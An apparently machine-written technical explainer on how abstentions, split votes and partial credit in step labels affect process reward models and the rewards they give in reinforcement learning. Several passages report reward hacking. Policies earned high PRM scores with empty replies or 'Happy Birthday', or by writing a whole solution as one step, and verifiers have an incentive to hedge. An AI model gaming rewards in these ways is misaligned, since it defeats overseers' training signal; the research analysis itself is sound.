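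The harder medical questions also had more wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models that wrote the answers, was right 75.9% of the time on the easiest questions and 47.3% on the hardest. The missing labels therefore come disproportionately from questions where errors are common. A model that can identify hard questions can correct for this, but not for any extra tendency to skip wrong answers within the hard group.

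Abstention rates also vary between individuals. On the hardest questions, the middle half of the physicians abstained at rates from 7% to 41%, so whether an answer received a label depended heavily on which physician was assigned to it.

### Learning from the abstention itself

If people mainly skip borderline cases, a skip is evidence that the case is borderline. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan use this evidence in training by fitting a classifier jointly with a model of when the labeler answers. The information gained from seeing whether the labeler answers is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the probability of an answer. It is greatest when r is one half and zero when the labeler always or never answers, because the outcome is then known in advance.

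The study found a small benefit from choosing label requests partly for what an abstention would reveal. In simulations with a moderately informative labeler and 900 requests, this cut the avoidable error by about 23%, but that was only about 0.01 percentage points of total error, and the improvement was uncertain in the other settings. On the consumer complaints, the full method had an error rate of 23.1% after 600 requests, compared with 23.2% for a method that only allowed for the chance of getting no answer. The study also used the benchmark's labels in place of people's answers, so it didn't test how the method performs when answers are wrong. Recording abstentions takes little effort and is worthwhile, but on this evidence it doesn't replace the missing verdicts.

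### A PRM that learns to abstain

A PRM can also have a way to withhold judgement. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, trained one without any step labels. They marked every step of a solution as right if the final answer was right and as wrong otherwise, which mislabels many steps. To soften the effect, the PRM divides its probability between right, wrong and a third state called the buffer. The buffer counts towards whichever label the step has. For a step labeled right, the loss is

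$$\ell = -\log(p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{buffer}})$$

and for a step labeled wrong, p_wrong takes the place of p_right. Suppose the PRM gives a step 0.2 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.7 for the buffer, and the label is "wrong". The loss is 0.22, compared with 2.30 if the buffer didn't count. A mistaken label therefore has much less influence on a step that the PRM is unsure about.

But the PRM can also reduce the loss to zero, whatever the label, by putting everything into the buffer. Sun and colleagues observed that training could collapse in this way, leaving a PRM that always abstains. To prevent this, they randomly decide at each step whether the buffer counts, with the probability that it counts equal to the buffer's value. If it doesn't count, the PRM receives the full penalty for having no verdict.

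They offer a proof that this prevents the collapse, but its direction is reversed. They derive an infinitely negative gradient as the buffer approaches 1 and conclude that training pushes the buffer down. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient pushes the buffer up. The average loss is also still lower when the model abstains. If 60% of the labels on some kind of step are "right", an output of 0.6 and 0.4 with no buffer matches the labels and has an average loss of 0.67. An output of 0.98 for the buffer and 0.01 for each verdict has an average loss of 0.10.

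The remedy may still work in practice. Ordinary training code treats the result of the draw as fixed, so whenever the draw excludes the buffer, training pushes the PRM back towards a verdict. In a test on a fifth of the data, the random draw raised the PRM's ProcessBench score, which combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, from 28.5 to 34.3. Removing the buffer from the last step and tripling that step's weight raised the score further, to 49.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from forcing a verdict on the last step, where the final answer is the best guide.

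These differences are rough, because the score changed erratically with the amount of data. It was 49.1 with 20% of the data, 41.7 with 40% and 53.0 with all of it. The last score is far above the 28.9 of a similar PRM trained on rollout estimates and a little below the 56.5 of one trained on PRM800K. However, the buffer absorbs errors in automatic labels, and nobody has shown that it rises on steps human labelers would skip.

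### Seeking out the uncertain steps

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. Their method, ActPRM, requests labels only for solutions that the PRM is unsure about. The PRM has several output layers, called heads, which share one language model but start from different random values. Each head scores every step. ActPRM requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average score lies between 0.05 and 0.95 or their scores vary by more than a set amount. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.05, a judge would abstain in the same range of average scores where ActPRM requests labels.

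A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then finds the first error in each selected solution. ActPRM matched the result of training on a full pool of 100,000 solutions while using half the labels. It scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. Duan and colleagues then applied the method to more than a million solutions and kept about 60% of them. The resulting PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, the best result at the time for a model of its size.

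ProcessBench can't fully test this approach, because it contains only solutions on which at least three experts agreed. The steps that a PRM finds hardest probably include many that experts dispute, and the benchmark doesn't show whether QwQ-32B labeled those well. Model judges also rarely abstain. In MedQADE, seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of the answers, and two of the strongest never did, although Philipp and colleagues ran them at their lowest reasoning settings.

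ActPRM can also miss steps that the PRM labels incorrectly with high confidence. Lightman and colleagues looked for such steps by showing labelers solutions that the PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In smaller experiments with a PRM as the labeler, they estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Unlike ActPRM, their method needs an answer key.

Seeking out uncertain steps has another drawback with human labelers, because people are most likely to skip those steps. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan simulated a labeler who usually abstained on ambiguous items. The labeler answered only about 20% of requests when they chose the most ambiguous items, and about 40% when they used methods that accounted for possible abstentions. Those methods also had about 72% less avoidable error, though this lowered total error by only about 0.05 percentage points. On the real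 complaints, where people answered most requests, choosing the most ambiguous items worked best when the budget was small.

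## Split votes and partial credit

A score of 0.5 can mean that a step has an even chance of being right, or that it is half right. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model checking mathematics rates a solution's final answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means certainly correct and 5 means uncertain. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 0.5 to a proof whose overall logic is sound but which contains minor errors or leaves out details. A judge can be completely sure that a proof deserves that 0.5. If both sets of scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined in one dataset, a PRM could not distinguish a doubtful solution from a slightly flawed one.

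### Two halves of a proof

A proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n can have two steps. Step 1 shows that n³ − n is even, and step 2 shows that it is a multiple of 3.

Suppose each step cites a theorem that the labeler only half remembers. The labeler gives step 1 an even chance of being right and, assuming that step 1 is right, gives step 2 an even chance too. Multiplying is then the correct thing to do:

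$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{step 1 right}) \times P(\text{step 2 right} \mid \text{step 1 right}) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The probability that a two-step proof is correct is the probability that step 1 is correct times the probability that step 2 is correct given that step 1 is. Suppose both steps rely on the same half-remembered theorem, which the labeler gives a 0.5 chance of being right, and nothing else is in doubt. Step 2 is then certain if step 1 is correct, so the proof has a 0.5 chance of being correct. A labeler who judged step 2 in isolation would give it 0.5 as well, and the product would be 0.25, half the correct value.

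Now suppose the labeler has no doubts. Step 1 covers even values of n but omits odd ones. Step 2 correctly states that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, but never shows that n³ − n is the product of three such numbers. Each step gets half credit, so the product is again 0.25. Here that number is meaningless, because the chance that the proof is complete is zero, and a grader who weighted the two steps equally would give it half marks. The product also depends on the layout, because the same half-finished argument would score 0.5 if the model had written it as one step. By contrast, if a model splits a step with a 0.5 chance of being right into two parts, the chances of the parts still multiply to 0.5, for example as 0.8 × 0.625.

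Competition graders instead add up points and then apply limits. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four parts worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. A flawed lemma limits the total to 5 out of 7. A grader who applies this limit already knows the proof is wrong, so a score of 5/7 doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that the proof is right.

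### Training on a split vote

When two of three labelers accept a step, a majority label records a 1. A soft label keeps the split by setting the target to q = 2/3. If the PRM gives the step a probability p, the cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. With the majority label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. A PRM that gives the step 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 against the majority label but 1.54 against the soft label. A PRM that gives it 2/3 has a loss of 0.64 against the soft label.

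Soft labels need no special training method, because training on the three votes separately, as two 1s and a 0, gives the same average loss and the same best p as training on the soft label 2/3. A project can therefore decide later whether to use soft labels, provided it stores the individual votes and not only the majority.

Majority labels also distort the scores of whole groups of steps. If each labeler accepts a certain kind of step two times out of three, a majority of three labelers accepts it 74% of the time, so a PRM trained on majority labels learns a score of 0.74. With 31 labelers per step, it learns about 0.97, although opinion is just as divided.

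Whether that certainty is a fault depends on why the labelers disagree. If they hold different standards of rigour, the two-thirds figure reflects a real difference among mathematicians, and the majority label erases it. If the step is simply true or false and each labeler sometimes misjudges it, more votes should produce more certainty, and the soft label is wrong because it stays near two-thirds however many votes are collected.

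### What a fraction leaves out

Two acceptances out of three and 20 out of 30 give the same soft label, but the larger vote is much better evidence. Suppose the quantity of interest is the share of all competent labelers who would accept the step, and every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset. After K acceptances in N votes, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion, with parameters α = K + 1 and β = N − K + 1. Its mean and standard deviation are

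$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}}$$

| Votes | Soft label | Mean of the Beta distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Agreement among three people is only weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree. Most projects would treat a unanimous vote as settled, so the row for unanimous votes may be the most useful.

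The difference between small and large votes is even greater when the step has a definite answer. Suppose half of all steps are correct and each labeler is independently right 70% of the time. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the step is correct by 0.7/0.3, and each rejection divides them by the same amount, so the probability depends only on the margin between acceptances and rejections. A 2–1 vote, with a margin of one, makes the step 70% likely to be correct, while a 20–10 vote, with a margin of ten, makes it 99.98% likely. Both votes give a soft label of 0.67, which is close to the first probability but far too low for the second.

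### Weighting labelers by reliability

That calculation assumed that everyone is equally reliable and that the project knows how reliable they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's reliability without having any of the right answers. Applied to steps, their method gives each labeler j two rates: a_j, the chance of accepting a correct step, and b_j, the chance of rejecting an incorrect one. It then works in a loop:

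1. Take the share of labelers who accept each step as a first guess at the chance that it is correct.
2. Estimate each labeler's two rates by comparing their votes with these guesses.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the chance that each step is correct.
4. Repeat the previous two stages until the numbers settle.

If π is the overall share of correct steps, the recalculation in stage 3 is

$$\text{odds that the step is correct} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{j \text{ accepts}} \frac{a_j}{1-b_j} \prod_{j \text{ rejects}} \frac{1-a_j}{b_j}$$

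Suppose labeler A is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect steps, B and C are right 60% of the time, and half of all steps are correct. B and C accept a step and A rejects it. The odds that the step is correct are 1.5 × 1.5 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so it has only a 20% chance of being correct, although the majority accepted it.

The method fails when labelers share a mistake. Suppose labelers A, B and C judge 100 steps, of which 60 are correct, and all three label 80 of the steps correctly. The other 20 steps swap the order of two limits without justification. A correctly rejects all 20, but B and C accept them because they believe the swap is always allowed.

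The loop still rates A as the least accurate, because it can explain every vote by treating B and C as infallible and A as someone who rejects a quarter of the correct steps. The true explanation fits the votes less well because the method assumes that people err independently. If B and C had each wrongly accepted half of the 40 incorrect steps through independent mistakes, they would have disagreed on about 20 of them, but they never disagree. The method therefore overestimates their accuracy when they share a misconception. Test steps with known answers would expose the misconception only if some of those steps swapped limits.

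Differences in labelers' standards cause a similar problem. Labelers who insist on a proof of every lemma will often be in the minority, and the method will rate them as unreliable. The method also needs several votes on each step and many votes from each person, so it can't be used on datasets in which only one person labels each step.

### Fractions that nobody voted on

Rollout estimates measure how often one model succeeds when it continues from a step, whereas vote shares measure how people judged the step. A score of 0.5 from 8 successes in 16 attempts therefore doesn't indicate human doubt, because none of the attempts is a judgement of the step.

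*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (January 2026) measured how far these labels differ from human ones. It used seven models to generate rollouts from steps in PRM800K and marked a step correct if any rollout from it succeeded. The labels matched the human verdicts on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using stronger models didn't improve agreement. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

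The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, a language model reads each successful rollout and cancels the success if a later step had to correct the step being judged. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the models used. It can't help when every rollout from a correct step fails, because a failed rollout doesn't show which step caused the failure.

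The second remedy is noise-aware training. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. They replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold with that score, then retrain on the revised labels and repeat. The table gives results for three PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Labels used in training | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
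|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Rollout labels with repaired steps corrected | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Corrected labels that the PRM then revised | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Both remedies clearly make the PRM better at finding errors, but they help less with choosing solutions. A single answer from the same policy was right 72.7% of the time, and using the PRM trained on raw rollout labels to choose among eight answers did worse than that. A plain majority vote among the eight reached 75.8%, almost the same as the best PRM in the table.

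Letting a PRM overwrite its own labels is also risky. The researchers justify it by saying that little noise remains after the first remedy, so when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. Yet with the models they used to build their training set, the corrected labels still disagreed with people on about 31% of the PRM800K steps. The method improved the ProcessBench score anyway, probably because many of the errors were irregular and the PRM learned the broader pattern. It would be a poor way to clean human labels on hard steps, because if an expert caught a subtle error that the PRM had not learned to detect, the PRM would strongly disagree and the method would overwrite the expert's correct label.

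Rollout labels are least trustworthy when only one or two attempts succeed. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained PRMs on different quarters of a public dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems that include images, labeled by the same rule with 16 rollouts per step. One quarter held the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and another gave priority to solutions that mix correct and incorrect steps. The two had similar shares of steps labeled incorrect (12.6% and 11.0%), but the mixed quarter produced the better PRM. The researchers think this is because the low-success quarter contained many wrong steps that a lucky rollout had marked correct. When they selected solutions for both a good mix and high success rates on the steps labeled correct, a PRM trained on a tenth of the data matched one trained on the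 full dataset.

### Learning from the counts

A different way to handle noisy fractions is to keep the counts. In BetaPRM, the method of Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the PRM doesn't have to match K/N. It predicts a whole Beta distribution for the chance of success, described by its mean μ and its concentration κ, which is α + β in the formula above. A high κ means a narrow distribution. Training then maximizes the probability of the observed count:

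$$P(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K} \frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = \mu\kappa, \quad \beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$$

Here B is the Beta function, a standard integral that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the PRM predicts a mean of 0.5 for a step with 16 rollouts. If κ is very high, the loss is 1.6 when 8 rollouts succeed and 11.1 when all 16 do. With κ = 2, every count from 0 to 16 is equally likely and the loss is always 2.8. A confident prediction, meaning one with a high κ, therefore lowers the loss only when the predicted mean is close to the observed fraction. An extra penalty lowers κ where the two are far apart. Removing this penalty reduced accuracy in best-of-16 selection by about one percentage point.

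The learned κ reflects how closely the success rates of similar-looking steps cluster around the prediction. In the table of votes, the concentration grows with the number of people asked, but the learned κ can't reflect the amount of evidence because every step in this training set has 16 rollouts. A low κ can mean that the PRM can't distinguish easy continuations from hard ones, even when every mathematician would accept the step.

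Across four base models and four benchmarks of problems with images, BetaPRM's average accuracy in best-of-16 selection was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than that of a standard PRM trained on the same data. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which penalized solutions with many uncertain steps. The standard PRM had no equivalent penalty. BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates also allowed a program to stop generating solutions once one was reliably ahead, which used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly improved accuracy.

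On a benchmark of human step labels, however, BetaPRM was no better overall than the standard PRM, scoring between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher depending on the base model. This would be expected if κ describes the completing model's prospects rather than the correctness of the step.

A PRM's probabilities may also be inaccurate, and they can be too high even when it ranks solutions well. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, an October 2026 follow-up by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, compared predicted success rates with those observed in new rollouts. BetaPRM's average squared error was 0.225, worse than the standard PRM's 0.209, although it still chose solutions slightly better (55.7% correct against 55.0%).

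They trace such errors to two sources. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success rate of the model that made the training labels, and q₂ that of the model now writing solutions:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

A PRM might give a step 0.8 when the labeling model succeeds 90% of the time and a weaker new model succeeds 50% of the time. The score is then 0.1 too low for the first model and 0.3 too high for the second. More training data could correct the 0.1 but not the 0.4 gap between the models. BayesianPRM combines several scoring heads, gives more weight to those that best predict held-out counts, and then shifts the weight towards the lower scores. It reduced the squared error to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy to 56.5%. Lowering the scores makes sense when a strong model supplied the labels and a weaker one writes the solutions, but it doesn't help with a step on which people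 disagree.

### Marks out of seven

Partial credit works best when graders share a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues had a language model use reference solutions to draft a scheme for each of 145 competition problems in ProofBench, their dataset of 435 model-written proofs. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable, then scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They used the schemes as guides, so a valid alternative method could earn full marks. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

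Ma and colleagues used these scores to build ProofGrader, an automatic grader. It gives OpenAI's o3 model the problem, a reference solution and the marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. In a single run without the reference solution or the scheme, o3's scores differed by 1.68 points and were too generous overall, with proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points getting an average of 1.7 points too many. Without a scheme, o3 could identify relevant work in a proof but not how little of the problem that work solved.

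Even with the scheme, ProofGrader gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. It over-credited proofs that relied on a false central claim but followed the scheme's outline or used sophisticated methods, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap. It under-credited proofs by deducting points twice for one flaw, requiring too much detail, or penalizing an early slip in an otherwise correct argument.

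The scores also depend on which scheme the grader uses. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, its agreement with the experts fell. The new scheme was not necessarily worse, because two sensible schemes can divide seven points differently. A score of 4/7 therefore has a precise meaning only alongside the scheme used.

Finer scores are still useful for choosing between proofs. ProofGrader chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and its choices averaged 4.14 points. A judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, and perfect selection would have averaged 4.62. Part of the difference between the two graders comes from ProofGrader's marking scheme, because graders without one also did worse. But if all 16 proofs for a hard problem are wrong, a judge with only two verdicts can't rank a nearly finished proof above one that made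 no progress.

Reducing scores to two labels also creates odd boundaries. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) counts 6 and 7 as correct and lower scores as incorrect, but describes both 5 and 6 as "largely correct". A proof that scores 5 therefore gets the same label as one that scores 0, and the opposite label from one that scores 6. Kohli and colleagues lost similar information when they merged uncertain and incorrect statements in their urology cases.

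Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found that a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded weak proofs too generously. It graded 385 solutions to 2025 olympiad problems from 0 to 7 in one pass, and almost never gave less than 3. Only 32% of its scores were within one point of the human score, whereas always guessing the most common grade would have achieved 56%. The model could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it couldn't judge how much progress an incomplete one showed.

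RefGrader finds the reference solution closest to the proof, breaks it into main ideas, divides seven points among them and then grades the proof. Versions of this procedure brought 61% to 67% of scores within one point. Supplying a reference solution without dividing up the points brought only 29% that close, so the improvement on this dataset came from the rubric.

For their own set of 90 proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues asked people to grade from 1 to 4, because they expected a scale from 0 to 7 to make human graders less consistent and much slower. They note that choosing between 6 and 7 can come down to taste. They then converted the four grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7 to compare them with the model's scores. The converted scores look as fine-grained as olympiad marks but still contain only four levels of human judgement.

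### When doubt becomes half credit

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses three levels. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. Mathematicians scored an initial set of model-written proofs in this way, and Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the score s. If the verifier answers s′, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

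This reward gives credit for near misses, but it can also encourage an unsure verifier to choose the middle score. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 45% chance of deserving 1, a 45% chance of deserving 0 and a 10% chance of deserving 0.5. Answering either 1 or 0 earns 0.50 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.55. The verifier therefore does best by answering 0.5 ("minor errors"), the verdict it rates least likely. Rewarding only exact matches would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize confusing 1 with 0.5 as much as confusing 1 with 0.

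A related problem is that a verifier could predict the right score while inventing flaws to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model that checks whether the flaws exist and justify the score, and they multiply the verifier's reward by its rating. This should also discourage hedging, because a verifier that answers 0.5 out of doubt has to name a minor flaw that the second model can confirm. With this check, the second model's average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

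They eventually used the two models to label new proofs without people. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the checking model reviews every analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets 1. Suppose five analyses find nothing wrong and three find the same fatal gap. A majority vote would accept the proof, but this rule gives it 0 if the checking model confirms all three reports and three is enough. This works better for proofs than a majority vote, because a real gap is still a flaw when most analyses miss it.

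Proofs that fit neither condition were either sent to experts or removed from the dataset, so the training data may still lack the hardest cases. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labeling entirely. In spot checks, its labels agreed well with those of experts.

### Credit for agreeing with a panel

Medical educators use script concordance tests for questions that divide experts. The student reads a short, ambiguous case with a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives a new finding and rates how it changes that option, from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) to +2 (much more likely or appropriate). Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that a 0 means the finding makes no difference. It doesn't mean that the student has no opinion.

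A panel of experienced physicians answers the same questions individually. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the *most popular* answer. Suppose 15 physicians consider whether a normal white cell count makes appendicitis less likely:

| Answer | Panel members | Share of the panel | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
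| −1 | 8 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the most popular answer makes every question worth at most one point, but the resulting credits aren't probabilities, since they add up to 1.88 here. A PRM that had to predict physicians' answers should train on the shares, which add up to 1. The credit of 1.00 for −1 would hide that nearly half the panel chose something else.

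One criticism is that the test rewards conformity. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which reports a test scored against 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. If the whole panel shares an outdated belief, a better-informed student loses points, as labeler A did in the limits example. Fournier and colleagues defend the method by arguing that these questions often have no external standard, because information is missing, several choices are defensible or the literature is divided. They also report that questions on which the panel disagrees somewhat separate experienced from inexperienced test-takers better than questions on which it agrees. Very wide disagreement, however, only adds noise.

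The scoring rule can also reward contradictory answers. If eight physicians choose +1 and six choose −1, a student who thinks the finding counts against the diagnosis gets 0.75, although the finding can't make the same diagnosis both more and less likely. The credit is reasonable if the case supports both readings, but not if six physicians misread it. The formula can't distinguish these cases. A larger panel, such as the roughly 15 members Fournier and colleagues recommend for important exams, makes the scores more stable but doesn't show why its members disagree.

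Students can also exploit the middle of the scale. In the appendicitis question, someone who answers 0 without reading the case earns 0.75. Fournier and colleagues advise writing questions whose most popular answers are spread evenly across the scale, because test-wise students soon notice if most are −1 or +1. An even spread limits the advantage of any fixed answer, although a cautious student may still do better than one who takes a strong view.

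Fournier and colleagues accept that the best scoring method is debated, and Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, point out that competing methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* adds that it is hard to give students clear and helpful feedback. A student who scores 0.75 learns that some physicians agreed, but not whether the reasoning was sound.

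*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to test language models on 194 emergency-room cases. As each new finding arrives, the model rates how it affects the competing diagnoses. The benchmark keeps the five-point scale but not the panel scoring. Two emergency physicians answered each item, and a third settled their disagreements. The models were scored on their agreement with the result, using a weighted kappa that penalizes a one-point difference a quarter as much as a four-point difference.

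The two physicians chose exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so the single answer in the key often leaves out a disagreement between specialists. Mehandru and colleagues used three emergency physicians because recruiting 15 for every item would have been expensive. With two initial answers, a vote share could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The physicians' final rankings of diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. The best unaided model had a correlation of 0.63 with the settled ranking. When models also received the physicians' written reasons for every finding so far, the best figure rose to 0.84. Mehandru and colleagues note that the reasons may have helped partly by pointing to the diagnosis that mattered. But the reasons also contain information that a score from −2 to +2 can't express.

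## How an uncertain label becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, including steps like those that labelers skipped or disagreed on. Suppose a labeler marks a step "unsure" because it cites an unfamiliar theorem. The training code either turns that label into a target for the PRM or masks it. The trained PRM then scores the policy's new steps, and those scores make some kinds of step more likely and others less likely. The scores don't show the labeler's doubt, but they still depend on how the training code handled it.

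### A masked step still earns a reward

Masking removes a step from the PRM's loss, not from its output, so the PRM still scores kinds of step that nobody labeled.

Those scores can be badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward a policy with PURE, their method of crediting steps by the lowest score. The policy eventually learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. They attribute this to the PRM scoring each step without access to later steps, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. In another run, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM didn't detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

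Gadetsky and colleagues also found that a PRM trained on human labels gave high scores to empty or nonsensical replies. They then trained another PRM on the same solutions, replacing only the human labels with labels from their unsupervised PRM. The policy stopped giving empty replies but exploited the new reward in a different way, by writing its whole solution as one long step.

If a project wants doubtful steps to have no influence on the policy, it has to exclude them during the policy update. Setting their reward to zero doesn't do this. If the method adds up probabilities, a reward of zero means "certainly wrong". But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as its reward:

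$$r_t = \log q_t, \qquad \sum_t r_t = \log \prod_t q_t$$

Here a reward of zero means "certainly correct", because log 1 = 0. These rewards sum to the logarithm of the product score, so leaving a step out has the same effect as giving it a perfect score.

Setting the step's *advantage* to zero is safer. The advantage is the step's credit minus a baseline, such as the average credit for other solutions to the same problem. Training makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) set the advantage to zero when the verdict on a step conflicts with the verdict on the whole solution, such as when a correct step appears in a failed solution. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks to 44.0%, from 41.1% when every step received the whole solution's credit. They didn't try it on steps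 that labelers had found doubtful.

### Four ways to count "unsure"

In the invented example below, many labelers mark three kinds of step as "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". The last four rows give the score a PRM would learn under each rule if it matched the labels perfectly.

| | Easy correct step | Hard correct step | Obscure wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect / unsure (%) | 97 / 1 / 2 | 60 / 10 / 30 | 25 / 15 / 60 |
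| Unsure counts as correct | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unsure counts as incorrect | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Unsure is dropped | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Unsure gets half credit | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

If "unsure" counts as correct, a policy could earn 0.85 by writing something that most people can't check. The wrong step scores only 0.05 less than the hard correct one, so a small error in the PRM could reverse their order.

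Counting "unsure" as incorrect separates the wrong step from the hard correct one by 0.35, the table's widest gap between those two steps. But it also favours steps that are easy to check, putting the hard correct step 0.37 below the easy correct one.

Masking drops the unsure answers, which keeps the hard correct step's score close to the easy one's. It also favours steps that look plausible to the few people willing to judge them. The obscure wrong step scores 0.63 because 25 of the 40 verdicts on it were favourable. If everyone had answered "unsure", the other three rules would give 1, 0 and 0.5, while masking would give no label and the score would be whatever the PRM predicted.

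Half credit falls between the first two rules. It treats each unsure answer as a 50% chance that the step is correct, even though the hard step in this example is correct. More than half of the wrong step's 0.55 reward comes from unsure answers.

All four rules rank the three steps in the same order. If three solutions differ only in which of these steps they contain, best-of-N selection makes the same choice under every rule. That fits the results for PRM800K, where four scoring rules made little difference to selection. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

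Suppose the policy writes those three solutions, and the training method compares each step's score with the average of the other two. The hard correct step has an advantage of −0.02 if "unsure" counts as correct, −0.01 if it counts as incorrect, about −0.02 if it gets half credit, and +0.05 if the program drops "unsure" labels. Three of the four rules therefore make a correct step slightly less likely. If the policy writes only the easy and hard solutions, the hard step has a negative advantage under all four rules.

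Some methods, including the one Rahman and colleagues use, also divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. A rule that puts the scores close together then changes the policy almost as much as one that spreads them out. In the example, the wrong step is 1.1 standard deviations below the average if "unsure" counts as correct and 1.2 below if it counts as incorrect. Scores that are close together are still riskier, because a PRM error of 0.06 would be enough to rank the wrong step above the hard correct one.

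### When splitting a step pays

Now suppose the policy can replace the hard correct step with k easy ones, and the solution's score is the product of its step scores. If an easy step scores a and the hard step scores h, the replacement pays as long as

$$a^k > h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < \frac{\ln h}{\ln a}$$

| Rule | Easy step | Hard step | Splitting pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure counts as incorrect | 0.97 | 0.60 | 16 steps |
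| Unsure is dropped | 0.99 | 0.86 | 15 steps |
| Unsure gets half credit | 0.98 | 0.75 | 14 steps |
| Unsure counts as correct | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 steps |

If the labels were true probabilities of correctness, splitting a step wouldn't change the product. Splitting raises the product here because the labels also reflect how easy a step is to check. The hard step loses up to 30 points because some people couldn't judge it, and most of that loss disappears when the argument is split into smaller steps.

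This incentive isn't always bad, since most readers would prefer ten short steps to one dense step that proves the same thing. But the product is just as high when the ten steps are correct and easy to check but avoid the difficult part of the problem. The arithmetic shows only what the reward would favour, and experiments are needed to find out whether policies actually shift towards easy steps.

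### Sum, average, product and minimum

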